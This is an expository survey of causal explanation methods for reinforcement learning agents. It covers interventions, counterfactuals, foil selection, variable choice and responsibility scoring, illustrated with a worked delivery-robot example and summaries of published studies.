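# Automatic Causal Explanation of Reinforcement Learning Policies: Producing, Combining and Checking Explanations

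## What a causal explanation of a trained agent is

Reinforcement learning is a kind of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to act by trial and error. At each step the agent observes its situation, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. Training gradually changes the agent's behaviour to increase the total reward. Engineers have applied the method to games, robots, self-driving cars and medical treatment. Training produces a policy, a rule that assigns an action to every situation. Today the policy is usually a neural network, and people can learn almost nothing from its numerical weights about why the agent chose a particular action.

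A causal explanation of such an agent is an account of what made it act as it did, or of what made it succeed or fail. Something counts as a cause if changing it would change the result, or at least make the result more or less likely. This excludes the many things that correlate with an agent's action without influencing it. Automatic methods look for causes by computation, so that a developer or user can ask about the agent without anyone studying the case by hand. These methods differ considerably in how much human help they need.

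### The agent's task

Researchers usually describe the task as a Markov decision process (MDP). The survey *Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Deng, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) defines an MDP by a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function $P(s' \mid s, a)$ for the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and a reward function $R(s, a)$. The definition also includes a distribution over starting states and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action. An episode is one complete run of the agent. The policy $\pi$ picks the action in each state or gives each action a probability.

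The return is what the agent collects from step $t$ onwards:

$$G_t = \sum_{i=0}^{\infty} \gamma^i R_{t+i}$$

In words, add up the rewards and shrink each one by $\gamma$ for every step of delay. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 10 that arrives two steps later counts as 8.1. Since chance plays a part, the same policy can earn different returns from the same state, and the value of a state is the average of them, $V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_t \mid S_t = s]$. A second quantity, $Q^\pi(s,a)$, is the average return when the agent takes action $a$ first and follows the policy afterwards. The Bellman equation connects the two:

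$$Q^\pi(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V^\pi(s')$$

An action's value is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the state it leads to. In every state, the best policy takes the action with the highest value.

The rest of the definitions use an invented example. On each trip, a delivery robot chooses between a short route and a long one. The short route runs through a door, which is open on half of all trips. The battery is full on 80% of trips, regardless of whether the door is open. A lamp matches the door (on when the door is open, off when it is closed) on 95% of trips. The robot takes the short route only if the door is open and the battery is full.

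| Door | Battery | Share of trips | Return, short route | Return, long route | Robot takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| open | full | 0.4 | 6 | 3 | short |
| open | low | 0.1 | −2 on average | 3 | long |
| closed | full or low | 0.5 | −1 | 3 | long |

The policy is sensible given these returns. It earns 0.4 × 6 + 0.6 × 3 = 4.2 per trip, compared with 3 for a robot that always goes the long way and 1.7 for one that always goes the short way.

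### Seeing and doing

A structural causal model (SCM) puts the mechanism behind such a table into equations. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, define it by four parts: the variables inside the model, the background variables outside it, one function for each inside variable, and a probability distribution over the background. Each equation has the form

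$$v_i \leftarrow f_i(pa_i, u_i)$$

where $pa_i$ stands for the direct causes of $v_i$ and $u_i$ for background factors, or noise. For the robot the equations are:

- Door ← open with probability 0.5
- Battery ← full with probability 0.8
- Lamp ← matches Door with probability 0.95
- Route ← short if Door is open and Battery is full, otherwise long
- Return ← the table's entry for Door, Battery and Route, plus chance

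Drawing an arrow from each direct cause to its effect turns this list of equations into a causal graph. Each equation works in only one direction, so although opening the door tends to light the lamp, lighting the lamp does not open the door. The fourth equation is the policy, and in a real agent it is the one nobody can read.

Suppose an analyst has only the logs of past trips. The robot took the short route on 76% of trips with the lamp on and 4% with the lamp off. This difference would arise even if the lamp had no influence on the robot's choice. The door is open 95% of the time when the lamp is on and 5% of the time when it is off. The battery is full 80% of the time, and the robot takes the short route when the door is open and the battery is full. The expected rates are therefore 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76 with the lamp on and 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04 with it off.

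An intervention, written $do(X = x)$, sets a variable from outside. One deletes the variable's own equation, puts the constant $x$ in its place and leaves every other equation alone. Somebody who switches the lamp on by hand cuts its link with the door, which goes on being open half the time:

$$P(\text{short} \mid do(\text{lamp on})) = \sum_d P(\text{short} \mid \text{lamp on}, \text{door } d)\, P(\text{door } d) = 0.8 \times 0.5 + 0 \times 0.5 = 0.40$$

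Switching the lamp off also gives 0.40. The probability of the short route is 0 when we set the door to closed and 0.8 when we set it to open. So the door is a cause of the robot's choice and the lamp is not, although the lamp predicts that choice very well. An intervention can also set a variable by a new rule instead of fixing it at a constant. Deng and colleagues, for example, treat a policy as a "soft" intervention, which determines how the action is chosen but still lets the action depend on the state.

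Observing which actions were taken can lead to the opposite conclusion from intervening to set them. Bareinboim and colleagues describe a clinic where physicians give treatment 0 only to the oldest fifth of patients, who would not recover on either treatment. With the example's one free parameter set to 0.2, the records show recovery rates of 0 for treatment 0 and 0.25 for treatment 1. If the clinic assigned treatments without regard to age, the rates would be 0.4 for treatment 0 and 0.2 for treatment 1.

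Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues at DeepMind demonstrated the same problem in trained agents in *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (2021). Their agents walked a T-shaped maze with a grass or sand floor and a reward pill at one end. Agent A had trained only on mazes where each floor type always went with the same pill side, while agent B had trained on all four combinations of floor and side. On mazes that kept agent A's pairing, both agents went left with probability 0.996 when the pill was on the left. When the experimenters set the pill's position independently of the floor, agent B still went to the pill with probability 0.996, but agent A's probability fell to 0.536. When they set the floor instead, it almost completely determined agent A's choice and left agent B's near one half.

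For example, a delivery robot that read the lamp instead of the door would choose the same route as the original on 96% of trips and earn 4.06 per trip instead of 4.2. Few people would notice the difference in the logs. Switching the lamp by hand would reveal it, because the lamp-reading robot's probability of taking the short route would rise from 0 to 0.8.

### What would have happened on this trip

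An intervention concerns trips in general. A question about one particular trip calls for a counterfactual: what would have happened on this trip, given all that is known about it, had one thing been different. If $e$ is the evidence from the trip, $Y$ the result of interest and $Y_x(u)$ the value that $Y$ takes under background conditions $u$ once $X$ is set to $x$, then

$$P(Y_x = y \mid e) = \sum_u \mathbf{1}[Y_x(u) = y]\, P(u \mid e)$$

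The bracket equals 1 when the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. To use the formula, one infers the likely background conditions from the evidence, changes the variable, and recomputes the result under those conditions.

On 12% of trips, the lamp is on but the robot goes the long way. This 12% consists of 9.5% where the door is open and the battery is low, and 2.5% where the door is closed and the lamp is wrong. The battery is full in 2% of the 2.5%, measured as a share of all trips. On a trip where the lamp was on and the robot went the long way, an open door would have made it go the short way only if the battery was full, which has probability 0.02 / 0.12, or about 0.17. A full battery would have made it go the short way with probability 0.095 / 0.12, or about 0.79, so the battery is the likelier explanation of that trip. Over all trips, the door matters more, because setting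 it changes the probability of the short way by 0.8, while setting the battery changes it by only 0.5. An explanation that is correct for trips in general can therefore be a poor explanation of a single trip.

Answering a counterfactual question requires more knowledge than predicting the effect of an intervention. In *Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, Tsirtsis, De and Gomez Rodriguez (2021) point out that an MDP's transition probabilities do not determine counterfactual outcomes, so they rewrite the MDP with explicit noise, $S_{t+1} = g_S(S_t, A_t, U_t)$. For example, suppose two actions each succeed half the time. One hidden coin flip might determine the outcome of both actions, or each action might have its own flip. The transition probabilities are the same in both cases. But if the first action was taken and failed, the second would certainly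 have failed too if they share a flip, and would have had an even chance of succeeding if they don't.

The agent's own choice is easier to handle. If its policy is deterministic, an analyst can give it an altered situation and observe the action. For the environment, the analyst needs either assumptions about the noise or a simulator that can rewind an episode and rerun it with the same random numbers. Déletang and colleagues used a simulator of this kind.

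### Three things to explain

"Why?" can refer to the agent's choice, the consequences of an action, or the outcome of a whole episode. These three questions are easy to confuse, and a method that answers one may not answer the others.

When we ask why the agent chose an action, the action is the effect and the features of the situation are the candidate causes. In *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, Nashed and Goldman (2022) build an SCM that runs from features to state to action. It represents a fixed policy, so changing a feature in the model shows what that same policy would do. For agents that plan with a known MDP, they build a second model in which the candidate causes are rewards, transition probabilities and values. They then use formal definitions of actual cause and responsibility to identify and score the variables that caused a given action.

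Feature attribution, a popular alternative to causal explanation, scores each input by how much it contributed to the network's output, as in the method SHAP or the heat maps known as saliency maps. The survey *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes standard attributions as correlational and says they may not match the true mechanism. However, its stability test compares causal explanations only with random attributions, which is a weak comparison, and the objection applies to some attribution methods more than others. A method that varies the robot's lamp reading while holding the door reading fixed will give the lamp a score of zero. One that fills in the door reading from past trips with the same lamp reading will wrongly give the lamp credit. Baier, Keane and colleagues make a different objection in *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making*, that attribution may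 identify the features behind an action but does not explain how the action serves the agent's long-term objective.

That complaint leads to explanations based on an action's consequences, where the action is the cause and later states are the effects. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2020) explains behaviour this way. When asked why an agent in the strategy game StarCraft II built supply depots rather than barracks, the system answers that this gives the agent more supply depots, with the goal of destroying more enemy units and buildings. In such a question, the action taken is called the fact and the rejected alternative is called the foil. This kind of answer can describe the game correctly but still be wrong about why the agent acted. The short route gets parcels delivered sooner whether the robot reads the door or the lamp, so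 an explanation of the route's consequences would be the same for both robots. Checking whether the agent chose the action for those consequences requires a separate test of the explanation's faithfulness.

The third possible subject is the success or failure of an episode, where the effect is the return. Tsirtsis and colleagues look for a sequence of actions that differs from the recorded one in at most $k$ places and would have led to a better outcome. They apply this to cognitive behavioral therapy, to find how a few different decisions might have helped a patient who did not improve. Such a sequence shows what would have worked better, but it may not explain why the original decisions were made.

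On a trip with the door open, the robot chose the long route because the battery was low, and it delivered the parcel with a return of 3. That choice does not explain why the return was 3 rather than 6, since the short route would have averaged −2 at that battery level and a better outcome required a full charge.

Surveys often sort the field differently. Saulières (2025), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, classifies more than 250 papers by whether they explain the whole policy, a sequence of interactions or a single action. It also uses the common distinction between global explanations, which describe the whole policy, and local ones, which concern one decision. Either kind can be causal or merely descriptive.

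### From planners to learned agents

The earliest work on explaining MDP policies dealt with planners, programs that compute a policy from an MDP that a designer wrote. In 2007 Elizalde and colleagues proposed finding the one variable that an action affects most and reporting it in a fixed sentence. Khan, Poupart and Black (2009), in *Minimal Sufficient Explanations for Factored Markov Decision Processes*, considered effects beyond the next step. Their program computes how often the recommended action is expected to lead to each rewarding situation and multiplies that frequency by the reward. It then keeps the smallest set of these products that is enough to prove the action better than every alternative, and puts them into sentence templates.

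They tested it on a course adviser for students, with transition probabilities from the records of 14,000 undergraduates, and on a system that helps people with dementia wash their hands. The explanations were short. For course advice, 134 of 182 needed one term and the rest needed two. For handwashing, none needed more than six of a possible 19. Such an explanation proves that the action is best according to the designer's model. It works only where such a model exists and the action is optimal, and neither is guaranteed for a trained network.

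Causal models of learned agents date from 2019, when Madumal and colleagues first circulated their work. They found that earlier explanations for MDPs and reinforcement learning agents had no underlying causal model, so they introduced a structural causal model (SCM) in which each arrow is associated with an action. A regression program learns the model's equations from the agent's experience during training. In 2021, Déletang and colleagues ran experiments on agents that had already been trained, and in 2022, Nashed and Goldman gave a causal analysis of the planner's own computation.

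Madumal and colleagues' method needed a causal graph from an expert and a finite list of actions, and much of the later work has tried to remove these requirements. In 2023 Yu and colleagues used statistical independence tests to find the graph from data, and extended the approach to continuous actions. In *CausalXRL*, Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026) judged those tests too slow and instead estimated, for each pair of variables, how much one affects the other with the rest held fixed.

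### What "automatic" covers

*Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making* (Nashed, Mahmud and colleagues, 2025) divides explanation into four steps that many papers leave implicit: determining the question (the fact and the foil), finding the causes, selecting which ones to report, and putting them into words or pictures. It contributes mostly to finding causes, with some results on selection. It takes the question as given and uses sentence templates for the output. This is fairly typical of the literature, where "automatic" usually means that a program finds the causes once people have set up the problem.

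Part of this setup is naming the variables. Khan and colleagues could promise explanations with no extra effort from the designer, who had already specified the states, actions and rewards, because they assumed that the variable names were meaningful. When a network receives raw images or large grids, its inputs have no such names. In the strategy game that Zhang and colleagues studied, the state is a grid of 16 by 16 cells with 27 numbers in each, or 6,912 in all. Experts replaced these with counts of each type of unit. Zhang and colleagues considered having a program discover the concepts but decided against it because people would still have had to group, prune and align whatever it found.

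The next item is the graph, where automation has progressed further. Madumal and colleagues drew theirs by hand, arguing that the direction of causes is much easier to specify than the equations and can be checked against data. With a planner, the graph follows from the MDP. Zhang and colleagues learn theirs from replayed episodes, assuming that the list of variables includes everything relevant.

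Experiments also require an environment that the analyst can change. Déletang and colleagues used a simulator in which they could move the pill or change the floor. Where there is no simulator, as with medical records, a method has to rely on logs and assumptions. Déletang and colleagues also call their approach labor-intensive, since the analyst picks the variables and formulates the causal model.

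The choice of variables limits every later step of the explanation. If the list omits the robot's battery, an experiment on the door still finds a strong effect, but the 20% of trips on which an open door does not lead to the short route look like noise. If the door is missing, a method that uses only logs will make the lamp appear to raise the probability of the short route from 0.04 to 0.76.

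## Stating the question and choosing the variables

A search for causes needs a question and a list of candidate variables that could answer it. Nashed and colleagues set the question in the first step of their four-step procedure. They include no separate step for listing the candidates, although step 2, finding the causes, requires that list.

In their notation, the thing to explain is an event $\phi$. If the agent took action $a$ in state $s$ and the foil is $a'$, then

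$$\phi = \big(\pi(s) = a \text{ is true},\ \pi(s) = a' \text{ is false}\big)$$

Suppose the delivery robot takes the short route when the door is open and the battery is full. The fact is the short route and the foil is the long one. In step 2, closing the door or draining the battery makes $\phi$ fail, but switching the lamp does not, so the door and the battery are causes. Step 3, selection, might drop the battery if the user can already see its charge. Step 4, presentation, might then produce "The robot took the short route because the door was open."

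This method explains only the agent's choices. Nashed and colleagues state that it cannot explain why an action with uncertain results led to one result rather than another, so a customer who asks why a parcel came late needs a different method.

### Short route rather than what?

People often leave the foil out. *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2026) quotes the psychologist Denis Hilton, who held that every why-question contains an unspoken "rather than". "Why did the robot take the short route?" has at least four answers, depending on how the listener fills the gap:

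- Rather than the long route, as on Monday, when the battery was full but the door was closed? Because today the door was open.
- Rather than the long route, as on Tuesday, when the door was open but the battery was low? Because today the battery was full.
- Rather than the long route, considering what each one earns? Because the short route was worth 6 and the long one 3.
- Rather than staying at the depot? The robot has no such action, so the reason lies with whoever wrote its list of actions.

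*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) rules out foils like the last one, because a valid foil must be something the agent did not do but could have done in place of the fact. Winikoff's agents have hand-programmed beliefs, goals and preferences, so the effect of a foil is easy to see. One agent picks up its own staff card on the way to getting coffee. When asked why, it gives six reasons, including that a colleague with a coffee machine was out and that it prefers kitchen coffee to shop coffee. When asked why it took its own card instead of a colleague's, it gives two reasons, that it had its own card and that it preferred to use it. If the user names no foil, the program combines the answers for all valid foils. This avoids guessing the wrong foil but makes the answer longer.

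The alternative is to guess the foil, as people do in conversation. Besch and Gerstenberg (2026), in *Why Someone Asked 'Why'*, gave 200 people 15 short stories about everyday actions. One group read a question such as "Why did Sally open the window?" and chose what the questioner had in mind. Three other groups judged which event they expected next, which was closest to what happened, and which could have happened instead. Judgments of what could have happened instead predicted the choice of foil best, with a correlation of 0.82, against 0.62 for closeness and 0.58 for prior expectation. However, participants had only three options and understood the situations well, whereas users of a trained agent may not know what else it could have done.

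Besch and Gerstenberg also tested four language models, all now behind the best available. The most common model choice matched the most common human choice on 12 of the 15 stories for Llama 3.1 70B, 10 for GPT-5.2, and 6 and 5 for two small models. Because models make errors this often, a system that guesses the foil should state its guess in the answer so that the user can correct it.

### Which method answers which question

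The right comparison depends on the question, and some comparisons require much more access to the agent than others. In the table, "query access" means the analyst can give the policy any situation and see what it does. A surrogate is a simpler model that imitates the policy.

| Question | Kind of method | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Why did it do this? | Change features of the situation and see when the action changes | Query access; the network's weights if the method traces gradients or reads internal activity |
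| Why not that? | Find a small change that makes the agent choose the foil | Query access |
| | Compare the expected results of fact and foil | A simulator, or a model learned from logs |
| What if things had been different? | Give the policy the altered situation | Query access |
| | Rerun the episode with the change and compare the outcomes | A simulator, or logs plus assumptions about chance |
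| Why did it fail? | Find the steps where other actions would have changed the return | A simulator, or logs plus assumptions about chance |
| What is its strategy? | Fit a readable surrogate, or draw a graph of typical behaviour | Logs; query access to test the surrogate in new situations |

Methods in the same row can need different inputs. Saulières describes two kinds of graph that summarise a policy. Topin and Veloso's groups similar states automatically, and needs the policy, its value function and a record of its behaviour. The other needs only the record, but someone must first write descriptions of the states. It can then be used to answer questions such as "When do you perform this action?"

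Logs are enough to answer some causal questions if the agent has met the right situations. In 1,000 trips of the delivery robot, the lamp does not match the state of the door about 50 times. The robot never takes the short route on the 25 or so trips with the lamp on and the door closed, but takes it on about 20 of the 25 or so with the lamp off and the door open. This is good evidence that the door affects the choice of route and the lamp does not. If the lamp always matched the door, no number of logged trips could separate their effects, but two queries to the policy with the battery full would show which one matters.

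### Where the variables come from

The simplest choice is the agent's own inputs. Zhang and colleagues point out that this works for small control tasks such as Lunar Lander, where the agent receives a few readable quantities. It fails for images, because a colour picture of 96 by 96 pixels gives the agent 27,648 numbers. Computation time is another obstacle, since an exact search tests sets of variables and 20 variables form more than a million sets.

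Experts can supply a shorter list of variables, such as the unit counts that Zhang and colleagues used for their strategy game. They can also simplify the actions. AXIS, a system for explaining self-driving cars, groups low-level controls into macro actions such as a lane change. This makes the explanations easier to read, but they cannot account for a small correction halfway through the manoeuvre. Experts also tend to list what ought to matter, which may not be what the network uses.

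A variable can also be in the model without being a candidate cause. Nashed and colleagues call such variables the context and hold them fixed. A model of a house fire might include oxygen, but few people want oxygen reported as the cause. Putting the rewards in the context limits explanations to how actions change the world. Using a context keeps answers relevant and reduces the computation the search needs, but the program can never report anything in the context as a cause.

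For agents that see images, objects are a natural middle level. The game-playing agents in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) start from a list of objects with their positions, sizes and colours. Fixed formulas turn these into relations such as distance and speed, and a small network picks an action from the relations. The researchers then convert that network into a decision tree. Across nine Atari games, these agents scored about as well as ordinary ones or better.

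Delfosse and colleagues found a real counterpart to the robot's lamp in the game Pong. The opponent's paddle follows the ball, so a player can do well by watching the paddle. Ordinary agents scored highly, and heat maps of their important pixels looked sensible, but the agents could no longer catch the ball when the researchers made the opponent invisible. Removing the opponent's position from the distance relation forced the new agents to use the ball. This remedy works only because the named variables are the agent's actual inputs. Deleting the lamp from an analyst's list of variables would not change a robot that reads the lamp.

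Delfosse and colleagues took the list of objects from software that supplies it for Atari games, so their results don't show how to get it from pixels. Earlier systems that Saulières describes locate sprites, the small pictures that make up a game's characters, and fit a decision tree to their positions. A vision-language model, which links images to text, is a more general source. In *CDE* (2025), a language model identifies the target object from a description of a robot's task, and a vision-language model marks objects in the camera images. The marks can be wrong, so the policy learns to reproduce them from its internal representation. *CDE* was meant to help robots explore, and nobody has shown that the resulting variables make good explanations.

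Rountree, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models*, extract concepts from the last layer of a trained network. Their program, CCW-Net, adds a network that computes a vector for each concept and then chooses the action from those vectors alone. The concepts are lead pursuit, lag pursuit, climb and dive for an aircraft following another, and left, right and straight for a car that drives from pixels. People have to choose the concepts and label examples.

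The main finding is that a network can recognise concepts accurately without acting on them. An earlier program of this type, CW-Net, recognised the two pairs of aircraft concepts with 91% and 98% accuracy. Rountree and colleagues swapped concept vectors between similar situations and measured how the output changed. Only 50% of the effect came from the concepts that were present, the share expected if all four concepts contributed equally. CCW-Net, whose extra training penalises effects from absent concepts, raised this share to 94.5%. On the driving task, the share was 33% for CW-Net and 90% for CCW-Net, but CCW-Net copied the driver's actions less closely.

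These percentages describe the added network and do not show that the original policy used the same concepts. They also depend on the labels. In a separate test on the aircraft, making 10% of the labels wrong cut the share from 97.3% to 71.6%, while accuracy in recognising concepts hardly changed. Superfluous variables can also receive credit, as when a placebo concept added to the list was assigned 36% of the effect.

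### Learning the variables from the rewards

Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, have the agent learn its own variables. They start from reward decomposition, a method for tasks with several sources of reward. The agent learns a separate value $Q^i(s,a)$ for each source $i$ and takes the action with the highest sum. The separate values show which reward favoured an action, but not which part of the situation mattered for that reward. Lu and colleagues therefore add a mask for each reward:

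$$\bar{\alpha}^i = m^i(s) \cdot \psi(s)$$

Here $\psi(s)$ is the network's encoding of the situation, $m^i(s)$ is the mask, and $\bar{\alpha}^i$ is the part that remains. Training pushes these parts towards three properties.

**Sufficiency** means that each part contains enough information to predict its reward. Training reduces the gap between the sum of the predictions and the actual reward, $\mathbb{E}\,\|\sum_i R_\theta(\bar{\alpha}^i, a) - r\|$.

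**Sparseness** means that each part contains little else. In theory, this maximises $H(s \mid \bar{\alpha}^i)$, the uncertainty that remains about the full situation after seeing only the part. In practice, the program penalises large masks.

**Orthogonality** means that the parts for different rewards overlap as little as possible. Training reduces their mutual information $I(\bar{\alpha}^i; \bar{\alpha}^j)$, a measure of how much information one part contains about another.

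Suppose the delivery robot earns one reward for getting through the door and another for returning with charge left. For the first reward, the lamp is not sufficient because it is wrong on 5% of trips. The door and the lamp together are sufficient but not sparse, while the door alone is both sufficient and sparse. Orthogonality excludes the battery from this part because the battery belongs with the second reward. If the lamp were never wrong, it would satisfy all three properties as well as the door does. Lu and colleagues partly deal with such cases by naming some irrelevant features in advance, such as the score display in a game, and training the encoding to ignore changes in them.

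They tested two versions, R-Mask and Q-Mask. In R-Mask, the masks learn to predict rewards while the policy still receives the full input. In Q-Mask, the policy receives only the masked parts. The first game was Gopher, in which a farmer earns a reward of 0.8 for hitting a gopher and 0.15 for filling a hole. With ordinary reward decomposition, the heat map for the hole-filling reward highlighted the score display, which changes only after the reward arrives. R-Mask's masks highlighted the farmer, the gopher and the ground.

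R-Mask's sparseness and orthogonality terms had mixed results. In Gopher, R-Mask with both terms kept about 11% of the situation, and the agent chose the same action from the masked version 84.6% of the time. Without them, it kept 49%, and the agent chose the same action 79.9% of the time. In MsPacman, the two terms lowered this agreement from 88.2% to 65.8%. The player there can eat ghosts only after eating an energy pill, so the rewards depend on one another and are hard to separate. The orthogonality scores are difficult to interpret because higher values are better according to the paper's table but worse according to its text.

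A small grid world with a monster and a treasure gives the clearest test, because the correct masks are known. The treasure mask should hide the monster's coordinates, and vice versa. Q-Mask's average error was 0.51 and R-Mask's was 1.91, where an error below 1 counts as good. Lu and colleagues had judged R-Mask's masks better in the Atari games, partly by eye, so the opposite result in the grid world is a reason to distrust masks that merely look sensible.

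R-Mask also does not fully explain the agent's choices, because its masks show what predicts the reward, while its policy can use anything in the picture. Q-Mask fixes this by restricting the policy, but its agent received a reward of 19.8 in MsPacman, compared with 27.9 for R-Mask. Both versions must be part of the agent's training and need several sources of reward. Lu and colleagues did not run a user study.

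### Missing and merged variables

If the door is left off the list of variables, the lamp looks like a cause of the route choice in the delivery robot's logs. Controlling for more variables does not help while the one that matters is missing, and controlling for the battery makes the error larger. Over all trips, the robot takes the short route 72 percentage points more often with the lamp on than with it off. Among trips with a full battery, it takes the short route 95% of the time with the lamp on and 5% with it off, a difference of 90 points.

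Switching the lamp by hand would show that it is not the cause, even if nobody had thought of the door, but it would not identify the real cause. Queries to the policy can fail in a different way. The robot's network takes a door reading as input, so the program has to supply one even if the door is not on the program's list of variables. If the program always supplies "closed", the robot always goes the long way, and the battery appears to have no effect.

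Merging variables causes a different problem. Suppose an analyst combines the door and the battery into one variable, "good conditions", which is true when the door is open and the battery is full. This variable predicts the robot's route on every trip, so testing its predictive accuracy would not reveal the problem. But an owner who wants more short trips cannot tell from it whether to work on the door or the battery. Keeping the door open would raise the share of short trips from 40% to 80%, while keeping the battery full would raise it only to 50%.

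Merging variables can also make their effects cancel out. If a car steers by −0.5 in left turns and +0.5 in right turns, and both are equally common, a merged variable called "turning" has an average steering of zero, the same as driving straight. Measures of causal effect may not show that variables have been merged. When Rountree and colleagues merged two of their four aircraft concepts, the concepts in the list still accounted for 95.6% to 97.4% of the effect, compared with 97.3% for the full list.

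## Finding which features of the situation made the agent act

The basic experiment is simple. Keep the policy fixed, change part of the situation, and see whether the policy picks a different action.

Changing one feature at a time does not always reveal what made the agent act. The delivery robot takes the long route when the door is closed and the battery is low, and it would still do so if somebody only opened the door or only charged the battery. Testing each feature separately would therefore find no cause.

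### Actual causes and responsibility

Nashed and colleagues handle such cases with definitions from the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, which allow other features to change as well. Let $s$ be the actual situation, $X$ the feature or set of features under test, and $W$ a set of other features. Write $s[X = x']$ for the same situation with $X$ changed to $x'$. Then $X$ is a weak cause of the action if there are new values $x'$ and $w$ that meet two conditions:

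- **A:** $\pi(s[X = x', W = w]) \neq \pi(s)$. Changing $X$ and $W$ together changes the action.
- **B:** $\pi(s[W' = w']) = \pi(s)$ for every subset $W'$ of $W$, where $w'$ is the matching part of $w$. Changing $W$, or any part of it, without $X$ does not change the action.

An actual cause is a weak cause with nothing superfluous in it, so that no smaller part of $X$ is a weak cause. Its responsibility is

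$$\rho = \frac{1}{1 + |W|}$$

where $|W|$ is the number of features in the smallest $W$ that works. A feature that can change the action by itself scores 1, and one that needs a single other change scores 1/2.

With the door open and the battery full, either closing the door or draining the battery is enough to change the robot's route, so each scores 1. With the door closed and the battery low, opening the door changes the route only if the battery also becomes full, so $W$ contains the battery and the door scores 1/2. The same reasoning gives the battery 1/2. The pair {door, battery} is also a weak cause, but not an actual cause, because each member is already a weak cause on its own.

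| Situation | Route | Door | Battery | Lamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Door open, battery full | short | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Door closed, battery low | long | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Door open, battery low | long | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Door closed, battery full | long | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Switching the lamp off and closing the door together would change the short route to the long one, which satisfies condition A. But closing the door alone would also change the route, so condition B keeps the lamp at 0.

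### MeanRESP

Nashed and colleagues' program, MeanRESP, applies these definitions to every candidate set of features. For each set $X$ it works as follows:

1. Start with $W$ empty.
2. Try each possible setting of each $W$ of the current size. If that setting, or part of it, changes the action while $X$ keeps its actual value, the trial fails condition B and earns nothing.
3. In the remaining trials, give $X$ each of its alternative values and count how many change the action.
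4. Divide the total count by the number of trials, including the failed ones, and then by $1 + |W|$.
5. If the score is above zero, record $X$ as a cause and stop. Otherwise add one feature to $W$ and repeat.

Averaging can make a MeanRESP score lower than the responsibility in the formula. Suppose the door is closed and the battery is low. With one feature in $W$ there are four trials (battery full or low, lamp on or off), and the door matters in only one, so its score is 1/4 divided by 2, or 1/8. If the robot had ten useless lamps instead of one, the score would drop to 1/44, although the robot would behave the same way. Scores are therefore comparable only within one list of variables. Other versions of the program average over every size of $W$, or also divide by the number of values $X$ can take. Nashed and colleagues find no principled reason to prefer one version.

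The program can search either of Nashed and Goldman's two causal models. In the model of state features, the analysis is exact when the features take a limited number of values. In the model of rewards, transition probabilities and values, only the discount factor stays fixed, and changing a reward makes the planner recompute its choice. This second approach does not work on a trained network, because the network no longer contains the rewards in readable form.

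A test on a planning robot in a small grid shows how the two models complement each other. In one situation, the robot was two steps from breaking down and turned left. The time left before failure scored 0.85, the robot's location 0.68, and its being on an ordinary square 0.60. If the robot had headed straight for the nearby goal, it would have broken down on the way. In another situation, MeanRESP searched the rewards for causes of a left turn. When a repair carried a penalty of 1, the rewards at two goals were causes. When a repair gave a reward of 2, the reward at one of those goals was no longer a cause, because the robot now planned to collect repair rewards repeatedly and would never go there. The missing cause suggested that a reward was badly designed.

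Exact search is impractical with many features, so a sampled version tries random sets and settings. *Estimating Causal Responsibility for Explaining Autonomous Behavior* (Mahmud, Nashed and colleagues, 2023) studies the errors of this version. It never reports a false cause, because it records a cause only after finding settings that meet both conditions. It can miss a real cause, but the chance of missing one with score $\rho$ after $n$ independent samples is at most $(1-\rho)^n$, so weaker causes take longer to find. For a score of 1/8, this bound is about 7% after 20 samples and 0.1% after 50.

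### How responsibility differs from Shapley values

The popular method SHAP estimates Shapley values, which come from game theory. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the output when its actual value becomes known, taken over all combinations of other features that might already be known. The sampled version of MeanRESP computes something similar, but it ignores trials in which changing the other features alone already changes the action, and it gives less weight to trials that change many features. It can also score sets of features, while SHAP scores features one at a time.

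The robot with an open door and a low battery shows the effect. It takes the long route, and the battery has responsibility 1 and the door 0. If all unknown readings are equally likely, the battery's Shapley value is 3/8 and the door's is −1/8. The door's value is negative because an open door favours the short route and so counted against the robot's choice. Responsibility cannot express this. The example also contradicts Nashed and colleagues' proposition that a single feature's responsibility never exceeds its Shapley value. Their proof overlooks features that count against the action.

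In practice, the methods agree on most causes. Nashed and colleagues compared them on 60 situations from each of four environments, including a lunar lander and highway driving, and found that the lists of top causes differed by roughly 10 to 20% on average. Two versions of MeanRESP, built on an older and a newer form of Halpern and Pearl's definition, sometimes agreed less with each other than with Shapley values. We can't tell from these figures which method is best, because there was no correct answer to compare against.

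### What people thought of the explanations

Nashed and colleagues ran two online studies with people from the United States and Canada. In one, 189 participants watched three clips of a simulated car on a highway. After each clip, they ranked seven explanations by how well each would help someone understand the car. Four came from the causal framework and three from earlier methods that use rules of thumb. Participants preferred the causal explanation to the earlier method's explanation of the same type, whether the type was state features, rewards or transition probabilities. Causal explanations that cited state features ranked highest.

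One pair of explanations for a lane change to the right suggests why. An earlier method gave only the fact that the car was in the left lane. The causal method added that a collision in that lane was about two seconds away and that the right lane was empty. The causal explanation is clearly better, but it is also longer, and the study did not separate these two advantages. The study also asked participants only to judge how helpful an explanation seemed, not to predict what the car would do next.

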